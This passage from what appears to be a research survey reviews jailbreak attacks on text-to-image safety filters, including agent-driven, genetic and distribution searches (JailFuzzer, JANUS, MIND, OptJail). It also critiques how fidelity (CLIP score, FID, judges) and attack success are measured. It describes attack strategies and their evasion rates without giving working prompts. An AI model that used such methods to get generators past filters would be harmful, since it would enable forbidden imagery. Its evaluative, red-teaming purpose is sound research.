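In this literature, an agent is a language model that uses the result of each attempt to plan the next. Agent attacks combine fluent rewriting with the feedback that SneakyPrompt used. In Atlas (2024), one agent proposes new versions of a prompt and another selects among them. The agents receive the filter's result and any picture the prompt produced, so they can correct lost fidelity as well as failed evasion. More recently, Wen and colleagues have used a debate among several agents that have no access to the filters' scores or thresholds. The researchers count an off-target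 picture as a failure.

Rewriting prompts in a loop takes extra queries. JailFuzzer, the method in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024), needed about 15 queries per prompt against a trained text classifier in one configuration, and about three against a keyword list. Chen and colleagues found that OptJail, which uses a similar loop, succeeded on 63% of prompts within 5 queries, 78% within 10 and 99% within 50.

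Reusing a successful prompt avoids another search, but it works reliably only against text filters. JailFuzzer's reused prompts always passed text filters, but passed filters that examine the image only 50% to 69% of the time. SneakyPrompt showed the same pattern, because a new random seed produces a different image for the filter to check.

### Searching over strategies and distributions

The newest attacks try to learn what kind of prompt works instead of repairing one prompt at a time. In JANUS, Zheng and colleagues search over a probability distribution of prompts. The search is continuous rather than discrete because probabilities, unlike words, can change by small amounts. The method also separates preserving the meaning from exploring new wordings. Zheng and colleagues report that JANUS succeeds more often and uses less computation than earlier attacks.

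Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to infer which defences a service uses. Most earlier attacks recorded only success or failure. Their method, MIND, distinguishes four kinds of failure: a refusal in words, a blocked picture, a harmless picture that leaves out the forbidden content, and a forbidden picture that doesn't match the request. On the dog-banning service, the blanket on the sofa would be the third kind and the poodle on the beach would be the fourth. MIND keeps a running estimate of how the service filters requests and a memory of strategies that worked against similar defences. It submits a group of candidate prompts in each round, which uses up queries quickly.

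Part of the motivation is that services now combine several defences. *Transstratal Adversarial Attack*, a 2025 paper whose attack combines prompts from a language model with a genetic search, claims that earlier attacks mostly fail against such combinations. Results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues support this. When they combined a text classifier, an image filter and a method that steers the generator away from forbidden content, none of the six earlier attacks they tested succeeded more than 7.4% of the time.

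MIND itself succeeded only 24.2% of the time against the three defences combined. With the same language model, it had succeeded 80.0%, 89.5% and 55.8% of the time against them separately. Multiplying those rates gives about 40%, so the combination stopped more attacks than three independent defences would have. One possible reason is the conflict Wen and colleagues describe, in which a change that defeats one filter exposes the prompt to another.

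| Family | Access | Feedback | Typical weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words or tokens | Customer's access, often with a public text encoder | Pass or block, and the picture | Evasion: made-up words stand out | SneakyPrompt |
| Optimising strings | Text encoder or full weights | Encodings, gradients or noise predictions | Evasion: the text is garbled | MMA-Diffusion |
| Splitting a scene | Customer's access | None, or the picture after each edit | Fidelity: the parts may not recombine | DACA |
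| Rewriting by a language model | Customer's access | Little or none | Fidelity: the generator may draw the substitute | PGJ |
| Search by agents | Customer's access | Pass or block, and the picture, in every round | Efficiency: many queries per prompt | JailFuzzer |
| Search over strategies or distributions | Customer's access, sometimes with outside scoring tools | Responses to many prompts | Efficiency: many trials before the search settles | JANUS |

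### Why garbled strings gave way to fluent text

Garbled text suited the filters in use when those attacks were developed. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,432 prompts that plainly ask for forbidden content. A keyword list cut the share of prompts that produced a forbidden picture from 79.0% to 11.9%, and a trained text classifier cut it to 17.0%. The researchers compiled the list for this benchmark, which makes it look more effective than it would elsewhere, but MMA-Diffusion's strings still got past it in many categories because a keyword list can't include words that nobody has used before.

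The same strangeness gives the prompt away to other checks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that all but four of the targeted attacks in their 2024 survey produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar checker could detect. The four exceptions all used language models. A common measure of strangeness is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds each word hard to predict from the words before it. For a text of *n* tokens *w*₁, …, *wₙ*, it is

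PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *q*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁)),

where *q* is the probability the language model gives to each token. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports a mean perplexity of 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and 505 for the people's prompts it used for comparison, from a collection called I2P. The paper's own fluent attack scored between 569 and 653, so a perplexity cut-off that stopped Ring-A-Bell would let most of its prompts through.

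However, checks for strangeness also catch odd prompts written by people. A gibberish detector in the same study flagged 51% of the I2P prompts but only 26% to 33% of the fluent adversarial ones. Perplexity figures also vary between studies. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give 2,587 for I2P, five times the earlier figure, perhaps because they used a different language model or selection of prompts.

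The other reason for the change is that an LLM-based filter can work out what a made-up word stands for from the rest of the sentence. Fluency alone doesn't hide the meaning, since the "brown hound" of rewording A is still obviously a dog. The prompt also has to imply the dog without making it obvious, which attacks based on metaphor and visual resemblance try to do. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion did worst of five attacks against the trained text classifier, while the fluent attacks did well, especially MJA.

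Yang, Zhang and colleagues got a different result in 2026, with what appears to be the same classifier. MMA-Diffusion was the most successful of the six earlier attacks, with a success rate of 42.1%, compared with 24.2% for MJA. MMA-Diffusion's garbled prompts succeeded every time against Qwen3Guard, an LLM-based filter. This comparison covered only sexual content, whereas the benchmark has 14 categories, which may explain some of the disagreement.

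SneakyPrompt succeeded on about 24 of the 95 prompts against Qwen3Guard, an LLM-based filter. But it succeeded on only about 28 against a keyword list, the kind of filter it had beaten every time in 2023, so its low score against Qwen3Guard can't be attributed to that filter's ability to process meaning. Perplexity gives a stronger reason to use fluent text, because a service could stop most of Ring-A-Bell's prompts with a perplexity check, which takes little compute and doesn't analyze meaning.

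## How is faithfulness to the intended picture measured?

Researchers who compare attacks on hundreds of prompts need an automatic measure of how well each picture matches the intended one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found two measures in common use in 2024. Classification accuracy is the share of pictures in which an image classifier detects the intended content. If the prompt asked for a dog on a sofa, a dog classifier would accept even a black poodle on a beach. The CLIP score compares the picture with the whole target prompt.

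### How the CLIP score works

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for text and one for pictures, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Each network turns its input into a vector. Training moved the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together in direction, and moved the vectors of mismatched pairs further apart. If E_T and E_I are the two networks, the score for a target prompt *t* and a picture *x* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

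CLIP(*t*, *x*) = E_T(*t*) · E_I(*x*) / (‖E_T(*t*)‖ ‖E_I(*x*)‖).

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed this cosine in *CLIPScore* as a way to grade captions. Its rank correlation with 17,000 expert ratings of photo captions was 0.512. The best earlier measure reached 0.501 and needed human-written captions for comparison. In another test, the researchers swapped one noun in each true caption for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time.

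This is good evidence that the score can be used to identify the objects in a picture, for example to distinguish a dog from a cat. But the test involved choosing the caption that suited an ordinary photograph, whereas attack studies use the score to rate how well generated pictures, often of forbidden content, match a given text.

### Reading a score of 0.26

CLIP scores are cosines, so they could in principle reach 1, but Hessel and colleagues observed values only from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) shows that CLIP places texts and pictures in separate regions of its vector space, so the angle between a picture and a text is wide even when the text describes the picture correctly.

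Papers also scale the score differently. Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1, and warn that this factor suits only the version of CLIP they used, ViT-B/32. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) uses a larger version and multiplies by 100. Chen and colleagues, who developed OptJail, report the plain cosine from ViT-B/32. Their score of 0.288 for unmodified target prompts would be 0.72 on the first scale and, if the larger version gave the same cosine, 28.8 on the second.

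That 0.288 is a practical ceiling for their prompts and generator. Two other papers give comparable figures for ordinary pictures. *Modest-Align* (2025) scored the photographs in COCO, a standard research collection, against their captions. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) scored 22,000 pictures against long captions, then against altered copies of those captions.

The floor is harder to establish. One way to measure it is to score pictures against captions that belong to other pictures, as *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning* (2025) did to get a baseline for machine-written captions. Chen and colleagues did something similar for another purpose. They scored pictures generated for their sexually explicit target prompts against eight generic phrases for safe content, such as "modest clothing", and eight for explicit content. The safe phrases should have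 been wrong for most of these pictures, so their average score can serve as a rough floor.

| Text and picture | CLIP score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs and their captions | about 0.305 (mean) | *Modest-Align* |
| Pictures and their long captions | 0.303 (median) | *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* |
| The same pictures and altered captions | 0.294 (median) | *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* |
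| Target prompts and unfiltered pictures | 0.288 (mean) | Chen and colleagues |
| OptJail's threshold for accepting a picture | 0.26 | Chen and colleagues |
| Small photographs and their correct class labels | about 0.25 (most common) | *When Text and Images Don't Mix* |
| Target prompts and pictures from the weakest attacks | about 0.23 (mean) | Chen and colleagues |
| Explicit pictures and generic explicit phrases | 0.217 (mean) | Chen and colleagues |
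| Explicit pictures and generic safe phrases | 0.211 (mean) | Chen and colleagues |

For these prompts, then, the useful range runs from about 0.21 to 0.29. A reader can convert a score *s* into a position within that range:

position = (*s* − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

On a scale from the floor of 0.211 to the ceiling of 0.288, the threshold of 0.26 lies 64% of the way up and the weakest attacks about 25%. Dividing by the ceiling alone would be misleading, because the weakest attacks would then score 80% for fidelity and even the wrong safe phrases 73%. The floor is only approximate, because the safe phrases still describe pictures of people. A text on an unrelated subject might score well below 0.211, and using that lower floor would raise the attacks' percentages.

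A threshold from one study may not suit another. Correct class labels most often score about 0.25, presumably because a bare label describes so little of the picture, so a cut-off of 0.26 would reject many correct matches. Even the same prompts can have different ceilings. Yang, Hui and colleagues, who developed SneakyPrompt, measured 0.298 without a filter on the 200 prompts that Chen and colleagues later reused with a different generator. The two ceilings differ by 0.01, which is more than the effect of altering the captions in the table.

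### What the score misses

CLIP is much better at detecting objects than at telling which attributes belong to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave it pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. On three sets of synthetic pictures, CLIP chose the correct caption 56%, 51% and 50% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If an attacker wanted a brown dog on a red sofa, CLIP may therefore give a picture of a red dog on a brown sofa much the same score as a correct picture.

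*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews findings that CLIP does only slightly better than chance at telling apart captions that contain the same words in a different order. Its accuracy also drops sharply when the answer depends on where objects are relative to each other, and it is unreliable on negation and counting. For a target prompt such as "two dogs chasing a cat", the CLIP score would be a poor guide to whether the picture shows one dog or two, or which animal is chasing which.

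These weaknesses inflate the scores of pictures that have the right elements in the wrong arrangement. Attacks that split a scene into parts should benefit most, because their usual failure is that the generator recombines the parts wrongly. How much this matters depends on the forbidden content. A service that bans all pictures of dogs can ignore the arrangement, but whether a picture shows violence may depend on who is doing what to whom.

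Errors of detail also have little effect on the score. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), a collection of captions with deliberate mismatches, the average scores were between 0.30 and 0.35, at least as high as those of correct captions in the table above. Long captions are also a problem because CLIP reads at most 77 tokens. The captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* averaged 150 words, and for 43% of the pairs the alteration came after this limit and had no effect on the score. If a long target prompt mentions the dog only at the end, the score may not depend on the dog.

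Words written in a picture can also distort CLIP's results. *Scendi Score* (2024) shows pictures that CLIP grouped by their lettering instead of their subject. A sofa with "dog" printed on a cushion could score too high against a prompt asking for a dog. The score can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of picture. *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts for Higher Text-Image Correspondence in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) reports inconsistent scores for a collection of street scenes and uses a different measure there. CLIP's training data is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of it resembles the forbidden pictures in attack studies.

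Fidelity is measured against the target prompt, which is in plain language, so the score's weakness with garbled text matters less. *RePrompt* (2023) found that a meaningless string of symbols scored higher with "dog" than the word "animal" did. This would make the score useless for comparing a picture with a garbled adversarial prompt.

Researchers disagree about how far better training could fix the problem with arrangement. Koishigarina and colleagues trained simple classifiers on CLIP's text vectors and picture vectors separately, and these identified which attribute belonged to which object at least 95% of the time. Both sets of vectors therefore contain the information, but the cosine between text and picture makes little use of it. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors, without changing either network, improved the matching considerably. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues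 that no arrangement of CLIP's vectors can represent objects, attributes and relations correctly all at once, even in a simplified world. The two results are compatible, since a correction can help a good deal without making the score perfect. Attack studies could adopt the correction with little effort, though nobody appears to have tested it on forbidden pictures.

### Comparing pictures with pictures

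The most direct test of fidelity is to generate a reference picture from the target prompt with the filter off and compare the attack's picture with it. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network trained on labelled photographs. The cosine similarity between the network's vectors for the two pictures averaged 75.5% over successful attacks on FLUX.1-schnell, the generator they had used to develop the prompts. The same prompts gave 64.5% on Stable Diffusion XL and 68.2% on DALL·E 3.

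These percentages also need to be compared with the score of the unmodified target prompt, which would itself fall below 100% against its own reference because the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. A reference picture contains many details that the attacker never asked for, such as the shape of the sofa, and an attack scores lower if its picture differs in them.

An outsider can't switch off a commercial service's filter, so the reference image may have to come from a different generator. Some of the measured difference then comes from the models' different styles. Yang, Hui and colleagues left this comparison out of SneakyPrompt's search because the attacker never receives the blocked picture.

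They did, however, use unfiltered pictures to evaluate the results, with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This measure compares two sets of pictures and can't score a single one. A network called Inception turns each picture into a vector, and each set is summarised by the mean μ of its vectors and their covariance Σ, which describes how they spread around the mean. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

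where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean more similar sets.

Yang, Hui and colleagues measured the distance between several sets of pictures and about 40,000 real pictures of the forbidden kind. As reference points, pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the target prompts without a filter had a distance of 113, and pictures of cats and dogs had a distance of 299. SneakyPrompt's pictures had distances between 129 and 184 when it attacked filters on Stable Diffusion. On DALL·E 2, the distance was 187 for new prompts and 243 for reused ones. The reused prompts had passed DALL·E 2's filter every time, but the distance for their pictures was closer to that of the cats and dogs than to that of the unfiltered pictures.

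FID ignores which picture belongs to which prompt. If an attack produced exactly the right set of pictures but matched each one to the wrong prompt, so that a request for a dog on a sofa returned a poodle on a beach, the FID would be zero even though no picture matched its prompt. FID can show that an attack's pictures are of the right general kind, but checking whether each picture matches its prompt requires another measure.

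### Vision-language judges and human raters

A vision-language judge is a model that answers questions about a picture. For the dog on the sofa, a researcher could ask whether there is a dog, whether it is brown, whether it is asleep, and whether it is on a red sofa. The share of "yes" answers is a fidelity score, and the separate answers show which details are missing. The picture of the sofa with only a blanket on it would get a "no" to the first question.

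The judge can also give a single grade. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to grade from 1 to 5 how well generated pictures showed an object with a given attribute. An unrelated picture gets 1, the right object without the attribute 3, and the right object with it 5. If the prompt were "a brown dog", the black poodle would get 3 and the blanket 1. Such judges make mistakes, so their agreement with people needs checking, as CLIP's does. A commercial model may also refuse to grade forbidden pictures.

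To check CLIP, Chen and colleagues had four annotators rate, on a three-level scale, how well 200 pictures matched their target prompts, and they divided the CLIP scores into three bands.

| Human rating | Below 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.26 | Above 0.26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | 39 | 7 | 3 | 49 |
| Partially aligned | 5 | 47 | 8 | 60 |
| Fully aligned | 4 | 9 | 78 | 91 |
| Total | 48 | 63 | 89 | 200 |

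The band matched the human rating for 164 of the 200 pictures, or 82%. Chance alone would produce about 36% agreement with these totals, so Cohen's kappa is 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 89 pictures above 0.26, the annotators rated 78 fully aligned and 3 not aligned. The 0.26 threshold also works against the attacker, because it would reject 13 of the 91 pictures that the annotators rated fully aligned.

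This supports the CLIP score as a coarse measure, at least for the mostly sexual content in the test. It doesn't show that people would notice a difference of 0.005 between two attacks, because the middle band alone is 0.03 wide. Such a difference could well be repeatable, since OptJail's scores varied by only 0.001 to 0.002 across random seeds, but it might still mean little to a viewer.

The raters were not independent either. According to the paper's ethics statement, only its authors inspected the generated pictures, so the raters had a stake in the result. The published table gives one rating per picture and does not show how often the four raters disagreed. They had a good reason to limit the viewing, since outside raters would have had to look at explicit material. Yang, Hui and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by testing prompts about dogs and cats.

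### Tuning and judging on the same score

OptJail and SneakyPrompt both use the CLIP score to guide their search and then report it as evidence that the pictures kept the intended meaning. OptJail uses the same version of CLIP for both purposes.

A CLIP score *s* is the picture's true fidelity *f* plus some error *e*. An attack that keeps trying until *s* reaches the threshold will tend to stop at a picture with a positive *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.26, every picture has a true fidelity of 0.25, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. A single picture then has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten pictures reaches it is 82%. An attack allowed ten tries would therefore usually report a success, even though every picture's true fidelity is below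 the threshold.

Deliberate optimisation can exploit CLIP's errors far more. *GLIDE* (2021) describes researchers using CLIP to steer image generators, and *CLIPAG* (2023) quotes an early warning that the resulting pictures may "fool the system through adversarial means". *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) showed that, after small, deliberate changes to the pixels, ViT-B/32 scored pure noise and unedited pictures higher than the output of a leading image editor that had followed the instructions. A modified model, CLIP-JEM, still scored the editor's output higher.

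A jailbreak has less room to exploit CLIP's errors, because the attacker controls the pixels only through the prompt. Some evidence also suggests that tuning on the CLIP score improves the pictures. Yang, Hui and colleagues compared the usual version of SneakyPrompt, which tunes on the picture's CLIP score, with one that ignored the picture and matched the encodings of the two prompts. The usual version's pictures had an FID of 108 from the unfiltered pictures, against 149 for the other version's (lower is closer). FID uses a different network from CLIP, so exploiting CLIP's errors can't explain the whole improvement.

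OptJail's results support the same conclusion. Its image filter, a vision-language model separate from CLIP, blocked more of the pictures once the attack used feedback from the CLIP score, which suggests that the pictures showed more of the forbidden content. But neither result measures how much of the increase in the CLIP score was genuine, and comparisons between attacks remain biased in favour of attacks that search using the score.

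The filter can also share the measure's errors. Stable Diffusion's original image filter also uses CLIP, to check the picture against 17 forbidden concepts. If CLIP fails to detect the dog in a picture, the filter lets the picture through, but the CLIP score is likely to understate the picture's fidelity for the same reason, which makes the attack look less successful than it was.

Chen and colleagues point out that a stronger vision-language model or human feedback could replace CLIP in OptJail. If the new model both guided the attack and graded the result, the measurement would become circular again. An independent test would generate new pictures from the final prompts with fresh random seeds and score them with a model that neither the attack nor the filter had used. People who didn't know which attack had produced each picture could also rate a sample. If an attack's lead shrank under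 this test, the size of the drop would show roughly how much of the lead came from CLIP's errors and lucky seeds.

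## How is success at getting past a filter counted?

Researchers can measure fidelity only when an attack produces a picture, and attacks on filtered services often don't. Papers therefore also report how often attacks get through. A bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts, or of the pictures generated from them, that a given filter lets through. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the study's definition of success. These definitions differ so much that two attacks with the same success rate may have achieved different things.

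### One attack, five success rates

In this example with invented numbers, an attacker has 100 target prompts for the dog-banning service and writes one adversarial prompt for each. The text filter passes 90 of the prompts, and the image filter passes 60 of the resulting pictures. A judge model, which automatically labels each picture a success or a failure, detects a dog in 45 of them. People check those 45 and confirm a dog in 30, while the other 15 show foxes and plush toys. Of those 30 pictures, 20 also match the target prompt, and the other 10 show mismatches such as a poodle on a beach.

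| What the study counts | Out of 100 | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt passes the text filter | 90 | Text bypass rate |
| The picture also passes the image filter | 60 | Bypass rate |
| A judge model also calls the picture harmful | 45 | Attack success rate |
| People confirm that the picture is harmful | 30 | Human-verified attack success rate |
| The confirmed picture also matches the target prompt | 20 | No settled name |

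All five rates are correct, so one paper could report this attack as 90% successful and another as 20%. In the earlier notation, the strictest count gives each target prompt *t* and its adversarial prompt *p* the value

*z* = T(*p*) · I(M(*p*)) · H(M(*p*)) · 1[*f*(M(*p*), *t*) ≥ τ],

where H equals 1 if people find the picture harmful, and the last factor equals 1 if the picture is similar enough to the target. The success rate is the average of *z* over all target prompts. Without the last factor the count is 30, or 45 if a judge model replaces the people. T and I alone give 60, and T alone gives 90.

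Some studies also divide by a smaller number. In the JANUS paper, Zheng and colleagues report image-stage success as a share of the prompts that passed the text filter, which here would be 45 of 90, or 50%. They define the overall rate as this share times the text bypass rate. The definition is sound, but it doesn't reproduce all their figures. For the rival attack QFA, with eight pictures per prompt, the product is 37.00% × 28.65% = 10.6%, but they report 25.3%.

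When the safeguard is inside the generator, every prompt counts as a bypass, so the bypass rate is uninformative. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures success against these systems by the average CLIP score.

The gap between 45 and 30 depends on the judge model's errors. If a share α of attempts truly succeed, the judge recognises a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures, then the expected success rate is

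TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on text models, but the formula applies equally to pictures. In its example, the true success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failures as successes on one system and successes as failures on the other.

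False alarms matter most when success is rare. In a hypothetical test where 2% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures would report a success rate of 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be false. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) rescored one earlier attack with a judge calibrated against human judgements, and the attack's success rate fell from 73.3% of prompts to 6.7%.

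In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a paper on attacks that put forbidden text into pictures, the judge model agreed with three volunteers in 92.5% of cases. This overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining errors favoured the attack.

### Attempts, pictures and queries

If an attacker makes five pictures for each of the 100 target prompts, and 20 prompts each yield one good picture, the attack succeeds on 20% of prompts but only 4% of pictures. The rescored run in *RISE* shows the same effect, with success on 6.7% of prompts but only 2.9% of pictures.

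Generating several pictures per prompt and counting only the best one raises the success rate without any change to the attack. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, JANUS succeeded on 12.4% of prompts with one picture each, 30.8% with four and 43.2% with eight. If every prompt had the same chance of success and the pictures were independent, the rate with eight pictures would have been about 65%. The shortfall suggests that some prompts work often and others almost never. Readers therefore can't calculate the eight-picture rate from the one-picture rate, or the reverse.

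Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of text jailbreaks that set one method's success rate over many attempts against another's rate on a single attempt. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request in which to succeed, while the second had one.

To test repetition alone, they then submitted each of 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with a setting that made its responses highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Repetition should help less against an image service with a text filter, because a filter that always gives the same verdict on a prompt will refuse every copy of a prompt it has refused once.

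The query budget is the number of submissions an attacker may make for each target prompt. Success can depend heavily on this budget, as it did for OptJail, so a success rate reported without it is little help in predicting how well the attack would work against a service that suspends accounts.

Papers often report the average number of queries per successful prompt, which can leave out the queries sent on failed attempts. Suppose 20 targets succeed after an average of 10 queries, and the other 80 fail after reaching the limit of 50 queries each. The paper could report 10 queries per success, but the attacker sent 4,200 queries to get 20 pictures, or 210 per picture.

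Some attacks search on a substitute model instead of the target. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* counts queries to a substitute for some methods and to the target for others. Queries to the substitute take computing time, but only queries to the target can alert the service. Kharlapenko and colleagues state their budget in calls to the target, which allows each run 2,500 calls to find strategies and 1,500 to apply the best five. At three pictures per prompt, the second stage tests about 500 prompts.

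### The choice of filter and target prompts

An attack tuned on the same filter used to test it has already adapted to that filter's mistakes, whereas a transferred attack has not. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the two success rates as different quantities, and comparing them gives little evidence about which method is better.

Other parts of the set-up can matter as much. In *PIXJAIL*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to rebuild eleven published attacks, then tested each in its original paper's set-up and under a shared protocol. In the original set-ups, SneakyPrompt passed the filter 100% of the time, as first reported, and DACA succeeded 28.3% of the time, close to its published 30%. Under the shared protocol, with the same generator, SneakyPrompt scored 53.0% and DACA 94.5%, reversing their order. The target prompts, filters and judging all differed between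 the two tests, so the reversal can't be traced to any one of them.

The rebuilt attacks generally matched the originals, with an average absolute error of 3.8 percentage points and a maximum of 16.1. The paper reports a lower average error, 2.1 points, because its calculation allows overestimates and underestimates to cancel.

A success rate also includes target prompts that would have worked without any rewording. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the plain requests from T2I-RiskyPrompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind one image classifier, 66.2% still produced a forbidden picture in at least one of two tries. For weapons and conflicts, the classifier lowered the share only from 84.6% to 81.6%. Four filters together reduced the overall share to 8.9%. A 70% success rate for an attack would therefore be a large gain against all four filters, but might be almost no gain against the image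 classifier alone.

Some of these prompts succeed because they ask for nothing forbidden. Of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, 31% to 52% succeeded unmodified, depending on the model. One of the supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A study can account for this by reporting how often the unmodified prompts succeed, or by testing the attack only on prompts that the service blocks.

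### Average fidelity when many prompts fail

Blocked prompts produce no picture for the attacker, so studies usually average fidelity over only the prompts that passed. Suppose attack A gets 60 of 100 target prompts past the filters, with an average CLIP score of 0.27, and attack B gets 10 past, with an average of 0.285. B's average may be higher only because it succeeded on the easiest targets. If each blocked prompt counts as 0.21, roughly the score of an unrelated picture in the previous section, the averages over all 100 prompts are 0.246 for A and 0.218 for B.

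In their test of MIND, Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured CLIP score, FID and perplexity only on successful attacks. They acknowledge that this biases the comparison towards weaker methods, whose scores come from fewer and easier prompts. This explanation favours their own method, which succeeded most often, and the size of the effect can't be determined from the averages. Scoring the attacks only on targets where all of them succeeded would remove the bias, but might leave few prompts. A joint count, such as the 20 in the example, avoids the bias because blocked prompts count as failures.

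### JailbreakDiffBench

Jin, Weng and colleagues tried to make these measurements comparable with *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark they presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in October 2025. It tests filters separately from attacks, using prompts and pictures labelled by people.

The prompt collection contains 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 plain requests for forbidden content and 2,000 adversarial prompts made with MMA-Diffusion. Annotators also relabelled I2P, a widely used set of supposedly inappropriate prompts. They reclassified 36.3% of it as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright violations, a category the original labels didn't include. A study that uses I2P without relabelling it may therefore count harmless requests that pass a filter as successful attacks.

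For the image filters, the researchers generated pictures with ten models and kept 6,000 harmless and 5,439 forbidden ones after annotation. Some results for both kinds of filter follow.

| Filter | Forbidden items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text: keyword list | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| Text: trained classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| Text: GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| Text: GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% |
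| Image: Multihead Detector, a CLIP-based classifier | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Image: OpenAI's moderation service | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Image: GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

An attack could look strong or weak depending on which filter it is tested against. The keyword list caught 13.2% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, whereas GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5%.

Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on seven generators, using 400 target prompts from eight categories. GPT-4o-mini served as the text filter and the Multihead Detector as the image filter. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the pictures were harmful and whether they matched the target prompt, and people then checked for harm. The counts differed widely for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

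| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful, by judge model | Harmful, confirmed by people | Pictures matching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% | 30.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 58.4% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% | 37.2% |
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% | 30.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 35.0% |

DACA's bypass rate was about eight times SneakyPrompt's, but DACA produced confirmed harmful pictures for 32 prompts and SneakyPrompt for 27. On a newer generator, FLUX.1-dev, DACA still had a much higher bypass rate, but SneakyPrompt produced more confirmed harmful pictures (8.00% against 4.50%). Most of the prompts that PGJ and DACA got through the filters had lost their harmful content.

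The first two columns are identical for the other three attacks on all seven generators, so every prompt that passed must have produced something the judge called harmful. This is more plausible if several pictures were generated from each prompt, and the last column suggests that they were. Ring-A-Bell got only two prompts through, so its 35.0% can't be a share of two pictures, but it could be 7 of 20. Most of the other percentages also fit ten pictures per successful prompt. If ten were generated, the last column is an average over the prompts that passed, and MMA-Diffusion's 58.4%, the highest, comes from only 19 of the 400 targets.

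The judge model's figures and the human ones differed by at most 0.5 percentage points, or two prompts out of 400. This is reassuring, but the human figure was never higher than the judge's, which suggests that people rechecked only the pictures the judge had flagged. Such a check would find false alarms but not successes the judge missed. Two prompts can also matter when successes are this rare. For PGJ on the generator HunyuanDiT, the judge counted seven successes and people counted five.

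Jin and colleagues' formal definition of a successful jailbreak requires the picture to match the target prompt, but their attack success rate leaves this out. Their table doesn't give enough information to work out how many targets got a picture that was both harmful and faithful. For DACA, the share could be anywhere from zero to 8%. Both properties must be checked on the same picture. With PGJ, 37.2% of pictures matched their targets, but only about one in nine of the prompts that passed the filter produced a harmful picture. Many of the matching pictures must therefore have resembled the scene but lacked the forbidden part, like the blanket on the red sofa.

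### Criteria that combine the conditions

Other recent studies combine some of the conditions. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a "toxic bypass rate", the share of prompts that pass the filters and produce a picture whose harm score exceeds a threshold. This measure allows one picture per prompt and doesn't require the picture to match any target. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give their judge a description of the forbidden element that each prompt should produce. This rules out unrelated harmful pictures, but for the dog-banning service a poodle on a beach could still count as a success.

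Sheng and colleagues come closest, with a general definition that requires both that the filter doesn't flag the picture and that a judge model finds it satisfies the original harmful request. They also describe a stricter option for filter tests, which counts a bypass only if the CLIP score is at least 0.26. They don't make clear whether the shared comparison used this option.

| Study | Who or what judges harm | Match with the target prompt | Pictures per prompt |
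|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Judge model, then people | Separate figure | Apparently ten |
| Zheng and colleagues | Automatic detector | Separate figure | 1, 4 or 8 |
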